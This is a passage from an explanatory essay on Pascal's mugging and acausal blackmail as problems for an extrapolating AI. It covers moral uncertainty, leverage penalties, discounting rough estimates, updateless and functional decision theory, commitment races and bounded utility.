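The second place is the idealized reasoners' uncertainty about morality. After centuries of reflection they may still be unsure which moral theory is right. They could treat this like any other uncertainty and weight the value of an option under each theory by the theory's probability. Suppose they are 98% confident in a theory on which some policy is worth 10, and give 2% to another on which it is worth −1,000. The policy's expected value is

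0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2,

so they reject it, even though they are almost sure that it is good. If they gave the second theory only one chance in a million, it would still decide the matter if the policy were worth less than about −10 million on that theory.

A moral theory that dominates the calculation may be harder to guard against than an ordinary mugging. The mugger's story conflicts with what we know about physics, which is a reason to give it a very low probability. A moral theory might make no unusual factual claims and differ from other theories only in counting some common act as a trillion times worse, so no observation could count against it in the same way.

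The sum also depends on how the reasoners compare the theories' units. Dividing all of the second theory's values by 1,000 would leave its ranking of options unchanged, but the expected value of the policy would become 9.8 − 0.02 = 9.78 and the reasoners would accept it. They could try to make the theories comparable by rescaling each so that its best and worst outcomes are the same distance apart. A theory with a 2% probability would then have 2% of the influence. But this method doesn't work for a theory on which things can always get better or worse, because it has no best or worst outcome.

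Longer reflection could make this worse, because the reasoners would discover more theories, and under this rule a single theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others. CEV's requirement of agreement does not prevent this if the reasoners all learn of the same theory and use the same rule. They might well reject the rule after seeing its consequences. They would then need another way to act under moral uncertainty, and the AI would have to predict which one they would choose.

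### Larger threats from less believable threateners

In the earlier blackmail example, conceding lowered the AI's utility by 10, so a threatened harm of 50 worked only at a probability above 1/5. If the threatened harm is 10 trillion, the threat works at any probability above one in a trillion. A threatener can therefore make up for being implausible by naming a larger harm. If the AI's utility has no lower limit, some harm will always be large enough to make it concede, unless the probability of the threat falls at least as fast as the harm grows. At the rates in the table above, the AI would concede to a threat of only 4 bits, because a harm of 2⁸ = 256 with a probability of 1/16 is an expected loss of 16, which is more than the 10 it loses by conceding.

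An AI that maximizes expected utility doesn't refuse a threat just because it is probably a bluff, and this one almost certainly is. In the earlier example, the threatener lost 1 unit by doing 50 units of harm. If the loss grows in proportion, doing 10 trillion units of harm would lose the threatener 200 billion, far more than the 10 it would gain from a concession. But if the AI can be relied on to concede, the threatener never has to carry out the threat and take that loss.

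Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued about whether the victim can learn anything from the number of people the mugger threatens to kill. One pointed out that a mugger who really could kill a vast population would still do better to exaggerate and ask for more money, so the number is irrelevant once it exceeds what the victim can check. Another replied that this only gives the victim a reason to think the mugger is lying, and that being 99.9% sure of the lie is nowhere near enough when the possible harm is so large.

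In acausal blackmail, no one tells the AI how large the threatened harm is, so it has to imagine the possible threats itself. If it ranks them by expected harm, it will focus most on the largest and least likely ones, and it can no longer take much reassurance from the fact that any particular distant agent is improbable.

### Penalizing influence over many people

All these cases depend on the probability falling too slowly as the stakes rise. Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested a reason why it should fall faster. If X people exist, only a few can decide the fate of all the others. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/X to being one of those few. Yudkowsky called this reduction in probability a "leverage penalty". With it, the expected number of lives at stake is about X × 1/X = 1, however large X is, so the mugger gains nothing by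 raising the number.

His objection in *Pascal's Muggle* concerns cases where the evidence is good. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and when the victim refuses, the mugger opens a burning hole in the sky. The victim still can't believe him, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits of evidence, which is more than a human brain could ever receive. It would always be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience.

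The penalty could also prevent an agent from accepting well-supported scientific theories. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. If the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive today could affect whether that happens. An agent with the penalty would have to reject the equations, no matter how well they fit.

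Yudkowsky then answers much of his own objection. Ordinary evidence is enough for stakes no larger than the visible universe. If the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability of being one of the early humans on whom it depends is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes roughly 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more.

For larger stakes, the agent can act reasonably while its beliefs remain strange. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth than when the mugger is lying, seeing it raises the probability of the mugger's claim from 1/X to a billion/X. The expected benefit of paying is then a billion lives, so the victim hands over the five dollars. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about someone who pays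 while almost certain that the mugger is lying. He preferred an agent that would see the sky open and conclude that its prior had been wrong, which goes beyond standard Bayesian updating. He admitted that he had not fully specified how an AI would do this.

The leverage penalty alone also doesn't make the sums converge. There are hypotheses about saving X lives, X + 1 lives, X + 2 lives and so on, and each would add 1 to the total. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. If there is one such hypothesis of each length, the total becomes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. He called this his best current idea for an AI's prior, but also described the proposal as weak and the problem as "wide-open".

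A mugger can also avoid the penalty by threatening a single being with an astronomically bad experience. The victim would then have power over only one other being, which isn't improbable. The penalty depends on the number of beings affected, so it protects an AI only if the AI's utility function limits the value of what happens to any one of them. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against a moral theory that treats a single act as astronomically bad.

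### Discounting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treated the problem as one of unreliable estimates. His 2011 GiveWell post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

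Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as an extremely rough estimate of the value of paying. Suppose that experience has taught an agent that the values of its actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that paying is worth X, but the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule averages the two means and weights each by how precise it is, which gives an adjusted value of

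X / (X² + 1).

This is 0.5 for X = 1, about 0.1 for X = 10, and about 0.001 for X = 1,000, so the mugger's claim is worth less as it gets larger. This matches Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more weight than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

A critic pointed out that the result depends heavily on the bell curve. Under that prior, an action worth 100 standard deviations is less probable than an average one by a factor of about 10²¹⁷¹. Under a simplicity prior the difference could be tiny, because a program for a world with 100 times the payoff may need only a few more bits. The critic thought that choosing a bell curve assumed the problem away, and that an agent using one could never recognise a real opportunity, whatever evidence it saw. Karnofsky replied that many people do hold priors closer to his and hadn't noticed what those priors implied about muggers. He accepted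 that whether he had refuted the mugging depended on this disagreement.

His adjustment is good advice for people comparing charities, because they have experience of what donations usually achieve. An extrapolating AI that considers every computable world has no comparable experience of worlds unlike its own. It could adopt a bell curve anyway, but its designers would need a reason to think the curve was accurate for extreme values, which almost never appear in ordinary experience.

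In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell's (2022) continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, on the ground that refusing to hand over one's wallet is obviously not irrational. It accepts that some long-shot gambles might still be worth taking under a prior that penalizes large payoffs.

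### Whether opposite muggers cancel

A simpler reply is that, even if the probabilities stay high, the possible gains and harms cancel out, because paying might just as easily kill a vast number of people as save them. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the mugger's demand to typing a random string of letters, which could conceivably cause a disaster in another world but could equally prevent one.

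The comparison works for the random string because there is no reason to expect one result more than the other. But the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others answered that someone who claims powers from outside the universe is either not an ordinary person or a liar, so the honesty of ordinary people is weak evidence about what he will do. That weakens the case for believing him, but the two probabilities cancel only if they are equal to an extraordinary number of decimal places, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they would be.

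Even nearly equal probabilities would not cancel out. Suppose there is about one chance in 10²⁰ that paying saves 10⁴⁰ lives and almost the same chance that it causes 10⁴⁰ deaths. If the first probability is larger by one part in a billion, paying still saves a net 100 billion lives in expectation. Opposite demands from distant agents could cancel in the earlier example because only 50 units were at stake, so a small imbalance was worth less than the concession. When the stakes are unlimited, any imbalance, however small, can be worth more than the concession.

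### Gambles offered to language models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested how language models respond to gambles, though with much less extreme stakes. GPT-5.2 took 99.2% of gambles that were better on average than a sure alternative and 2.6% of those that were worse. The corresponding figures were 83.5% and 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 82.9% and 53.6% for the older GPT-4o mini. When the gamble and the sure option had equal expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled only 27.8% of the time, so it seems to follow expected value closely, with some risk aversion.

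*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) comes closer to Pascal's mugging. It reports tests of 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. In the usual version, the prize is 2 if the first toss is heads and doubles with each further toss. Each possible game length adds 1 to the expected prize (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, and so on), so the expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

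When the researchers cut the game short or had the models consider repeated play, many models' answers moved towards the exact mathematical limits. Changing the player's stated wealth or occupation often had weak or inconsistent effects. A model may therefore give a human-sounding answer to the original game without a human-like reason. Neither study offered its models a mugger's bargain, but the finding matters for muggings because a model that refuses the familiar version might pay when the same gamble appears in a form it doesn't recognise.

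## Refusing threats by policy: updateless decision theory

An AI that reliably refused threats would avoid them from anyone who predicted its refusal. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) gets this advantage without committing beforehand, because it follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything, even if it has never considered the question before.

### Choosing from the prior

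A policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. UDT tells the agent to choose the policy π that gives the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π).

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is how good the outcome would be in that world if the agent followed π. UDT keeps worlds in the sum even when the agent's observations rule them out, whereas an agent using causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT) would first update its probabilities on what it had seen, which would remove those worlds.

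A game called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent using CDT or EDT would therefore bind itself to pay if it had the chance before the toss. If it hasn't done so and the coin lands heads, it keeps its $100, because paying can no longer win it anything. An agent using UDT pays even if it hasn't bound itself, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

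Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two ideas that FDT combines. In its notation, CDT maximizes E[U | do(action), observations], the expected utility of intervening on the action given what the agent has seen, while FDT maximizes E[U | do(decision rule)]. FDT is updateless because it does not condition on the observations. The agent also intervenes on its whole decision rule, using a logical notion of causation under which changing the rule changes what every copy of the agent does.

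Some problems need only one of these two ideas, updatelessness or a logical notion of causation. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless form of CDT would also leave the $1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the logical notion of causation produces cooperation. Resisting a distant superintelligence takes both ideas, because the AI has to treat the superintelligence's prediction as a logical consequence of its own policy and keep to that policy after working out that the threat exists.

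### Mechanical blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies its theory to a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it and cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

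As with the stock-market virus, CDT and EDT agents both give in to avoid the larger loss, although both would pay to commit to refusing if they could do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction.

An agent using FDT compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, its decision procedure responds to such a letter by paying. The blackmailer predicts this, so the letter almost certainly arrives and the agent loses $1,000. In the other, its decision procedure refuses. The blackmailer predicts that too and never runs the program, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses, even though it makes this comparison after receiving the letter.

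Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent still takes the letter into account, because the letter determines which part of its policy it is choosing. If a letter arrives, the agent chooses its response to letters, and otherwise it chooses its response to not receiving one. It doesn't treat the letter's arrival as fixed when it imagines responding differently, because the sender sent the letter based on a prediction of the agent's response.

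Refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that in 0.09% of cases, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still better than losing $1,000 by paying. The agent refuses even when it knows that the blackmailer has mispredicted it and that refusing will cost the full million. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if refusers are blackmailed rarely enough.

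### A contest between decision theories

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tested FDT in a simulation where agents reproduce according to how well they do. In the first game, a population of 10,000 played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator scored 1. One third of the agents always cooperated, one third always defected (as CDT recommends) and one third used FDT. Before each game, every player received a signal about the other player's type that was right 90% of the time.

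The FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified the other player as an FDT agent, and otherwise defected. In the first generation their expected score per game was 6.8, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. FDT agents came to dominate, and did so even when defectors started with a large majority, provided that occasional mutations kept supplying new FDT agents. But when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents defected against everyone and had no advantage; they needed an accuracy of around 65%.

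Topper also had agents play the transparent Newcomb game against a predictor that was 99% accurate, and FDT agents quickly took over. When he chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs. In his third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population, though he concedes that his CDT agents were rather shallow, because he had them ignore each other when estimating the average.

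None of these games involves a threat. The transparent Newcomb game comes closest, since the predictor reacts to what the agent would do after seeing the boxes' contents. The simulation supports the claim that agents do well by having a good policy when others can read it. But Topper's predictor always acts on its prediction, and some threateners may not.

### When refusing costs less than conceding

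In the running example of a distant threat, the AI loses 10 if it concedes and 50 if the threatener carries out the threat. Suppose some threateners predict the AI perfectly and threaten it only if it would concede, while others threaten it regardless of what they predict.

| Kind of threatener | Result if the AI's policy is to concede | Result if its policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens only an AI that would concede | −10 | 0 |
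| Threatens regardless | −10 | −50 |

If a share f of threateners makes threats regardless of the target's policy, a target that refuses loses 50f on average and one that concedes loses 10. Refusing is better only if f is below 0.2.

Prediction errors lower that limit. If the selective threateners mistake a refuser for a conceder with probability e, the expected loss from refusing is 50 × (f + (1 − f) × e). When e is 0.1, this loss is 9.5 if f is 0.1, so the AI should still refuse, but it rises to 11.75 if f is 0.15, so the AI should concede.

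Conceding at random helps the AI slightly. A threat is worth making only if the AI concedes with probability above 1/11, so an AI that concedes 9% of the time still deters every selective threatener that predicts it correctly. Against the others, its expected loss is 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 50 = 46.4 instead of 50, which raises the limit on f from 0.2 to about 0.216.

The size of the threatened harm matters far more. Refusing is better when f, the fraction of threateners who would threaten regardless of the refusal policy, is below the loss from conceding divided by the harm. If conceding loses 10 and the harm is 10 trillion, refusing is better only if fewer than one threatener in a trillion would threaten regardless.

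An AI cannot measure f among agents it can never observe, so it has to take the figure from its prior. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* illustrates how much can depend on the prior. An agent using UDT or FDT would normally defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But it cooperates with the rock if it believes that 90% of the opponents it might face cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with such a rock. Two agents with the same decision theory and goals can therefore treat the rock differently if their priors differ, and two extrapolating AIs could likewise respond differently to the same threat.

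The value of f also depends on the AI's policy. An AI that concedes once f passes 0.2 gives every threatener a reason to ignore predictions and threaten anyway, because doing so gains 10 from such an AI and loses only 1 against an AI that refuses. If the AI tried to concede only to threateners that would have threatened it anyway, it would become profitable to be one of them.

### Commitment races

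Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can go wrong for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether its present options result from someone else's past malice, so others can gain by creating bad options for it. It therefore wants to commit itself as early as possible, and so do the others. If they commit too soon, the result can be disastrous for everyone.

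Suppose two agents want the same thing. If one insists and the other yields, the first gains 10 and the second gets nothing. If both insist, each loses 50. An opponent can exploit an agent that follows the seemingly sensible strategy of insisting only if it sees the other yield. If the opponent foresees this strategy, it will insist, knowing that the agent will back down.

An agent could instead commit itself before it knows anything about the other. If it gives probability q to the other having done the same, committing itself is worth

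10 × (1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q,

which is positive when q is below 1/6. Two agents that each put q at 0.1 will both expect to gain 4, and will both lose 50. Each has chosen the best policy by its own prior. In the blackmail case, the threatener commits itself to threatening regardless and the AI commits itself to refusing regardless, so the AI suffers the full harm.

Thinking harder does not obviously help. An agent that models its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed itself and that its own best response is to yield, in which case it might have done better if it had not modelled the opponent. Even thinking about the opponent's incentives could reveal enough to have this effect, so agents have a reason to commit themselves after very little thought.

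UDT's supporters can say that an agent doesn't need to rush into commitments. Once it realizes it would have wanted to commit itself earlier, it can act as if it had, and it can work this out at leisure with its present intelligence. But the result depends on what its hypothetical earlier self is assumed to have known, and there is no accepted rule for deciding that. If the earlier self has all of the agent's current knowledge, including the knowledge that threats are common, it may decide to give in, and others will bully the agent. If it has too little of that knowledge, it will make commitments that the agent can now see are foolish.

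### Policies that depend on bad priors

Martín Soto, who had worked on UDT with Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that this difficulty comes from a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but others can also manipulate it through what it learns. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use would not avoid the trade-off, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned.

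Soto concluded that an updateless agent may be stuck with a bad prior. If it chose its policy while it had strange beliefs about other agents, it will keep acting on those beliefs in the situations where it decided not to let later information change its behaviour. Soto also concluded that agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies, as the two agents above did, even if each has an excellent decision theory.

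Yudkowsky replied in the comments that agents afraid of information did not seem updateless to him. When an updateless agent learns something, it simply responds as its earlier self would have wanted. So it should never need to stay ignorant, unless another agent is willing to lose value to punish it for knowing something.

Soto accepted this account of updatelessness and said his argument did not depend on the caricature. The agent can still learn, but it has to decide from its prior whether a given action should depend on a given piece of information, and no rule for deciding this works whatever the agent believes. He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it beats humans more easily but finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining with other superintelligences may be more like playing the copy. He thought it less than 50%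 likely that most superintelligences would converge on the same, highly updateless way of dealing with one another and coordinate easily as a result.

Yudkowsky seems right that nothing in UDT makes an agent avoid information. But he does not explain in his reply how an agent should choose a policy when it knows little about the other agents, which is the position of an AI reasoning about distant superintelligences.

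Part of the dispute concerns logical facts. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, paying the agent if the digit is even and charging it if the digit is odd. An agent that doesn't know the digit would want to be the kind that pays. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that one of the two cases was never possible. To stay updateless, it would have to keep giving weight to a mathematical impossibility, and there is no accepted account of how to do that.

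One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent stays updateless about its observations but updates on its calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still resist the blackmailer's letter. Soto objected that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of information and that other agents might exploit an agent that drew one. A more direct problem is that the compromise may fail against acausal blackmail, because an AI discovers a distant superintelligence's threat by calculation, not by receiving a letter. If the AI updates on calculations, it will treat the threatener's commitment as a settled fact and may then concede for the same reason an EDT agent would.

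### Far-fetched worlds that never drop out

Choosing a policy from the prior can make Pascal's mugging worse, because the policy can continue to depend on a wild hypothesis that an updating agent could usually ignore once it had enough evidence against it.

Suppose that an AI loses 10 units of value if it presses a button, and the button does nothing else. The AI's prior assigned a probability of one in a trillion to a world where a powerful being predicts the AI and creates 10²⁰ units of value if the AI is disposed to press the button after seeing evidence that no such being exists. The AI then sees this evidence, which makes the being 10¹⁸ times less likely. An agent that updates now expects a reward of only 10⁻³⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ units, so it doesn't press. An agent using UDT still evaluates the policy of pressing by its prior, which gives an expected reward of 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 100 million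 units, so it presses, and no further evidence would change its decision.

Most far-fetched worlds do no harm of this kind, because nothing in them depends on what the AI would do after seeing its actual evidence. Such a world adds the same amount to every policy's expected utility, so it doesn't affect the choice. The dangerous worlds contain something that predicts the AI. A prior over all computable worlds includes many of these, and, as with opposite muggers, their effects are not guaranteed to cancel.

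A policy of refusing discourages muggers who choose their victims by predicting how they will respond. But when the stakes are huge, refusing can still be the worse policy if even a tiny share of muggers choose victims some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the extreme case by assuming a utility function bounded so that expected utility sums are always finite, which means de Blanc's theorem about diverging sums does not apply. Their answer relies heavily on this assumption, which isn't part of the idea of choosing by policy.

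### Philosophers' objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why the paper on functional decision theory (FDT), which he had reviewed for a journal, had not persuaded him. He asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it became public. A blackmailer, who predicts people's behavior extremely reliably but not perfectly, wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing and being ruined, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but this victim is already being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

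The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more extreme case in his 2019 critique of FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb. A policy of taking the right box costs $100, while a policy of taking the left box kills the agent only when the predictor errs.

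Defenders of FDT accept this result but reply that the agent's own policy makes the situation in the story almost impossible, and that one should judge a policy by all the cases it covers. One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that if the predictors are perfect, most of the situations in which FDT does worse are logically impossible, and if they are imperfect, those situations are rarer than the ones where it does better. Another defender suggested that people facing blackmail can't assume they are the real victim, because they might be the hypothetical version the blackmailer is considering, and their decision determines which one they are. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and saw no argument that the point should matter to rational choice.

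Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. They say that even a supporter of CDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter used FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. People who use CDT do much better among those already being blackmailed, but people who use FDT may do better in the population as a whole because fewer of them get blackmailed. He accepts that the second comparison makes sense if the question is which rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life overall.

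That concession matters here because the designers of an extrapolating AI are engineers in this sense. They can choose its decision theory before it faces any threat, and they needn't decide whether refusing would be rational for a person who had already received one. But Schwarz adds that FDT would not always win even by the engineer's standard, since someone might punish agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. They have not defined fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes everybody who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment is for behaviour.

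Schwarz also describes a case without punishment. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably never have been born. He would prefer a miserable life to none, so FDT tells him to have children. A commenter replied that the story leads to an infinite regress of miserable fathers, and must end with an ancestor who had no reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that he never assumed the father's choice was certain to match his son's. Without that assumption there is no contradiction, and he could see no sense in which FDT agents do better.

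Several objections concern whether FDT is well defined. It still lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if the agent's program had a different output, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They hope the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz is less hopeful because, in an ordinary proof by contradiction, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so "if FDT recommended refusing, the letter would never have come" would be no truer than its opposite. MacAskill added that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. A distant superintelligence might predict the AI's choice using only a rough model, and FDT has no rule for how accurate the model must be for the AI to treat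 the prediction as depending on its own choice.

Schwarz would prefer to build an agent that uses CDT but has different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. In the standing example, the AI would need to value defiance at more than 40 units for refusing to be better than conceding. This could work for many agents, but it is awkward for an AI that is supposed to want only what people would want, because it would add a desire for defiance that people might not share. The AI might also act on this desire when there was no threat to deter.

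### Puzzles that UDT leaves open

By 2023, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, was no longer sure it was even on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that MIRI had perhaps presented FDT too much as a clear advance, and might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new problems. The problems he lists include commitment races and how to define logical counterfactuals. As far as he knew, none had a definitive solution, and most were wide open.

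One of them limits what Topper's simulation can show. Suppose most of a population uses UDT, a few members use CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. With Topper's payoffs and 90% of agents using UDT, a UDT agent that cooperates with everyone gets 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 on average. The UDT agents cooperate because they would get only 4 if they all defected. Each CDT agent then gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average by defecting. Topper's FDT agents avoided this because they could usually recognize each other, which an AI might not be able to do with agents it has never met.

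Another puzzle is that people have indexical values, meaning they care especially about themselves and their own surroundings. UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds without reference to "me" or "here". An AI that extrapolates human values would have to translate these values into such a ranking, and there may be several ways to do it.

UDT also treats different ways of counting observers as different preferences. An AI wondering whether a simulator is running a million copies of it would add up what its policy achieves in each possible world, weighted by that world's prior probability, instead of asking how likely it is to be a copy. If the simulator's world has a prior probability of 1/1,000, it keeps that weight however many copies the simulator runs, though the copies would count for more if the AI cared separately about what happened to each one. This takes away some of the simulator's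 power. But Dai asks whether the approach is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from.

Finally, UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and reason mathematically about how its choices relate to those of other agents. People can't do this, and it is unclear how they should reason about these relations. The idealized reasoners in an extrapolation start out as people, so they would have the same difficulty at first.

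### The search for an equilibrium without blackmail

In 2013, Yudkowsky hoped for an equilibrium in which blackmail does not benefit the blackmailer. Later that year, he suggested a way for agents to bargain when they disagree about what is fair. Under his proposal, an agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

Suppose two agents can gain a total of 20 by cooperating, and the second considers an equal split fair. If the first demands an amount d greater than 10, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 10/d. The first agent's expected gain is less than d × 10/d = 10, however much above 10 it demands. If it demands 19, the second agent accepts a little under 53% of the time. If the two merely have slightly different ideas of fairness and the first demands 11, they still reach a deal about 91% of the time. This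 is much better than a policy under which any disagreement ends in conflict.

The algebra proves that an agent can't gain by making excessive demands, but only if the agent can predict the other's rule, cares about its own expected gain, and can't change that rule by committing itself first. The result that an AI deters blackmail by conceding less than 1/11 of the time depends on the same assumptions. Those assumptions fail if the threatener has committed itself regardless of the AI's policy.

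Threats also affect what counts as a fair split. In some older theories of bargaining, including one by John Nash, each side's share depends on how much harm it could do if the talks failed. An agent can then increase its share by acquiring weapons it has no other use for. In 2022, the researcher Alex Appel proposed a "threat-resistant" method of dividing gains to remove this incentive. By 2024, Appel was working on unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies might not be very hard to compute. These results assumed that an agent's environment contains little information it would be better off not learning, which may not hold in a commitment race.

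Other proposals try to slow the race down. Under one, each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, so that an agent could withdraw its own in light of what the others had done. The delay would create new races, and two agents with no contact have no common clock or way to enforce the waiting period. Under another, each agent would favour opponents that visibly play their part in what it considers the best joint outcome, so others would gain by being cooperative and easy to read. This works smoothly only if the agents have similar ideas of the best outcome.

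*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left the much weaker claim that if both sides have already committed themselves and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method might keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

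## Limiting the stakes: bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

Yudkowsky and Soares could set astronomical muggings aside because they assumed that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Such a function is easy to write down. Let x be the amount of good in an outcome, measured for instance in happy lives above some baseline, with negative numbers for harms. Then let

U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k) when x is zero or positive, and

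U(x) = −(1 − e^(x/k)) when x is negative.

The number k sets the scale. An outcome worth k has a utility of about 0.63, one worth twice k about 0.86, and one worth five times k about 0.993. Utility stays between −1 and 1, however good or bad the outcome.

### What the bound achieves

Suppose a mugger's story has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of being true. He could at most turn the worst possible outcome into the best, raising utility from −1 to 1. His story can therefore change expected utility by at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰, whether it involves a thousand lives or 3↑↑↑↑3. If k is 10 billion lives and five dollars could otherwise do a thousandth of a life's worth of good, giving him the five dollars forgoes about 10⁻¹³ of utility. That is five million times the most his story could add, so the AI doesn't pay.

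The expected-utility sums also converge, so de Blanc's theorem no longer applies. An n-bit hypothesis with probability 2⁻ⁿ can now shift the comparison between two actions by at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. If there is one hypothesis of each length, those longer than 30 bits shift it by less than two parts in a billion in total. An AI that has evaluated the hypotheses of up to 30 bits and prefers one action by more than that can stop calculating, because the longer hypotheses cannot reverse its preference.

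The bound helps updateless decision theory (UDT) too. In the earlier example, an AI pressed a useless button because of a world with a prior probability of one in a trillion. Under the bound, that world could add at most 2 × 10⁻¹² to the value of pressing the button, whatever the being in it offered.

The AI's level of protection depends on k. The table assumes that the AI starts near the baseline and that the mugger promises only good things, so he can add at most 1 to its utility.

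| k, in lives | The AI pays five dollars if the story's probability is above about | A future with 10¹⁵ lives, compared with one with 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹³ | practically no better |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 630 times as good |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²³ | about 1,000 times as good |

Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a mugging can work even when utility is bounded, if the bound is very high. Lowering the bound prevents more muggings, but the AI then stops distinguishing between a future with a trillion lives and one with a thousand times as many.

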